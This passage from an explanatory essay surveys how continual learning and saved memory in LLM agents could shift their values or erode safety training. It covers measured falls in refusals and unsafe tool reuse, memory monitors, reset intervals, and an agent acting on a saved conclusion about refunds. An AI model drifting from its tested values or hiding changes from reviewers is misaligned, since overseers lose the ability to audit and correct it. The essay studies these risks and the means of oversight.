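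Abilities can drift too. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that saves a convoluted way of doing a simple task and keeps using it, which prevents it from finding a better one. Saved tools can also carry flaws into later tasks. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of similar tasks, where the second task in each pair needed more attention to security. The agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. In about half of these cases, the fault was in a tool the agent had made for the first task. The test does not isolate the effect of reuse, since an agent might have made the same mistake in a new tool.

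### How learning could change values

Seth Herd argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) that new beliefs can change what an agent's values lead it to do. He gives the example of a child who may always have cared about animals and becomes a vegetarian after learning that meat comes from killing them. Similarly, an AI system that aims to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people might conclude that some animals or AI systems count as people. If it saved that conclusion, it would apply the same values to many more beings. Herd thinks it would be hard to prevent such learning without also preventing useful learning.

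Reflection could reorganise a model's values. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this to a person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and comes to see them as special cases of one principle, such as maximising welfare. Such reflection can improve values, for example by increasing concern for animals, but it can also lead to terrible conclusions. A model with memory can save these reflections and act on them later.

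Byrnes is most concerned about learning that has no fixed end. He imagines a designer called Ev who creates humans 100,000 years ago, gives them drives such as a taste for sweet food, and tests them in the Africa of that time. When she returns today, they still have those drives, but she is surprised to find ice cream, hormonal birth control and video games. Her tests could not cover things that people had not yet invented. Byrnes therefore doubts that testing an AI system before release could give high confidence in how it will behave later if it keeps developing new ideas.

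Pope and others are more optimistic because they think it is usually easier to know what people want than how to achieve it. Byrnes uses himself as an example of their view. He does not know how to make a super-plague, but he knows he is against it. An AI system that had learned people's preferences could likewise apply them to things it could not yet do, and ask when unsure. Pope also expects alignment techniques, the methods developers use to give models the intended values, to keep working mostly well as models learn online. *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* quotes him pointing out that researchers can test this on current systems.

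Byrnes replies that the motive to help people must itself survive all the changes in the system's ideas and options. Shao and colleagues measured a fall in refusals, which shows that good behaviour does not always survive even a few rounds of ordinary learning. But they measured it in one older model, and it is much weaker evidence about a lasting change in values.

### Reading and deleting what carries over

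The best answer to Herd and Byrnes is that the danger depends on how a system stores what it learns. If the weights stay fixed and everything new is in readable notes, people can find a troubling conclusion and correct or delete it. They can also erase all the notes and return to the tested model. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* accepts much of this answer, rating the risks as much more severe when updates are unreadable and can take a model arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested. Readable notes would also give supervisors something to check besides the model's reasoning and actions.

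Software can do some of the checking. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines the retrieved notes before the assistant replies. It caught 97% of the failures caused by memory in the medical practice and 98% in the registrar's office. Judging from its other scores, about half of its warnings were false alarms, so using it to block replies would often interrupt harmless work.

Gradual changes in a memory can go unnoticed even when people can read it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that an agent's profile of a user can absorb outdated or misleading information and influence later choices, with no record of when or why the profile changed. Saving dated versions of the notes would help people notice such changes.

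Testing also becomes harder because a model has no real history before release. Developers could write an artificial history, but it might not resemble months of connected events. They could instead regularly test the system with its actual memory, much as Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested frozen copies, but this would cost more.

Saved activations and weight changes that a system carries forward are even harder to inspect, because both are large sets of numbers. Cartridges are easier to check than most, because each comes from a known document. A developer can restore an earlier copy of the weights, but cannot easily remove one belief from them and keep the rest.

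Weight updates can also damage good behaviour directly. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that a model's safety training is stored in the same weights as its abilities, so new learning could overwrite it. Shao and colleagues observed a decline in safety in small Qwen models after 200 steps of training on tasks the models had set themselves. In one of these models, extra safety training raised the share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original level.

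Passing a test before an update is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave after it. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) argue that testers who examine only a model's inputs and outputs cannot certify how it will behave once its weights change. Testers would have to examine the weights, the update method or the updated model. The conference talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) says that many alignment techniques assume a single, unchanging model.

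### Whether readable notes are enough

The answer to Herd and Byrnes works only if agents can learn what they need through notes. In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes imagines giving several linear algebra textbooks to a model whose training data contains nothing on the subject. A sentence about eigenvectors makes sense only to someone who already understands matrices, and the model, like the one with chess notes, would have to work through these ideas again for every token. He predicts that it could not use the textbooks to make further progress in linear algebra, however many notes it wrote.

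A commenter replies that the model could write explanations suited to how it processes text. The activations for those explanations could work much like updated weights, and reinforcement learning could train the model to write better explanations. The commenter agrees that current models are bad at this.

Nobody had run this experiment when Byrnes proposed it. The Fermat agents accomplished a great deal with fixed weights and shared notes, but their training already covered the field. If Byrnes is right, developers who want AI systems to found new fields will have to keep changing the weights and will lose much of the protection that readable notes provide.

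### What a reset costs

Every reset also discards useful learning. In Herd's version of the amnesia comparison, an office worker can follow written instructions but never learns which errors to watch for. Even a partial loss can hurt performance. GPT-6 Astra scored lower on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness discarded its reasoning after each move.

The best interval between resets depends on how fast an agent learns and how fast it drifts. An agent with a one-in-500 chance of picking up a bad habit in each episode will have the habit about 5% of the time if its operators reset it every 50 episodes, and 37% of the time if they reset it every 500. But if the agent takes 20 episodes to learn its job, it will spend 40% of its time as a beginner with the shorter interval and 4% with the longer one.

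Competition may push developers towards fewer resets. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* says companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the public access to agents with unlimited, unreadable updates. But it predicts that open-source versions will appear, and if these were much more capable, companies might feel pressure to match them.

Operators could keep more of the useful learning by deleting only the notes that caused a problem. The customer-service agent, for instance, could lose its conclusion about refunds but keep what it had learned about the products. Its operators would have to work out which notes had changed its behaviour and find every copy of the agent that had already read them.
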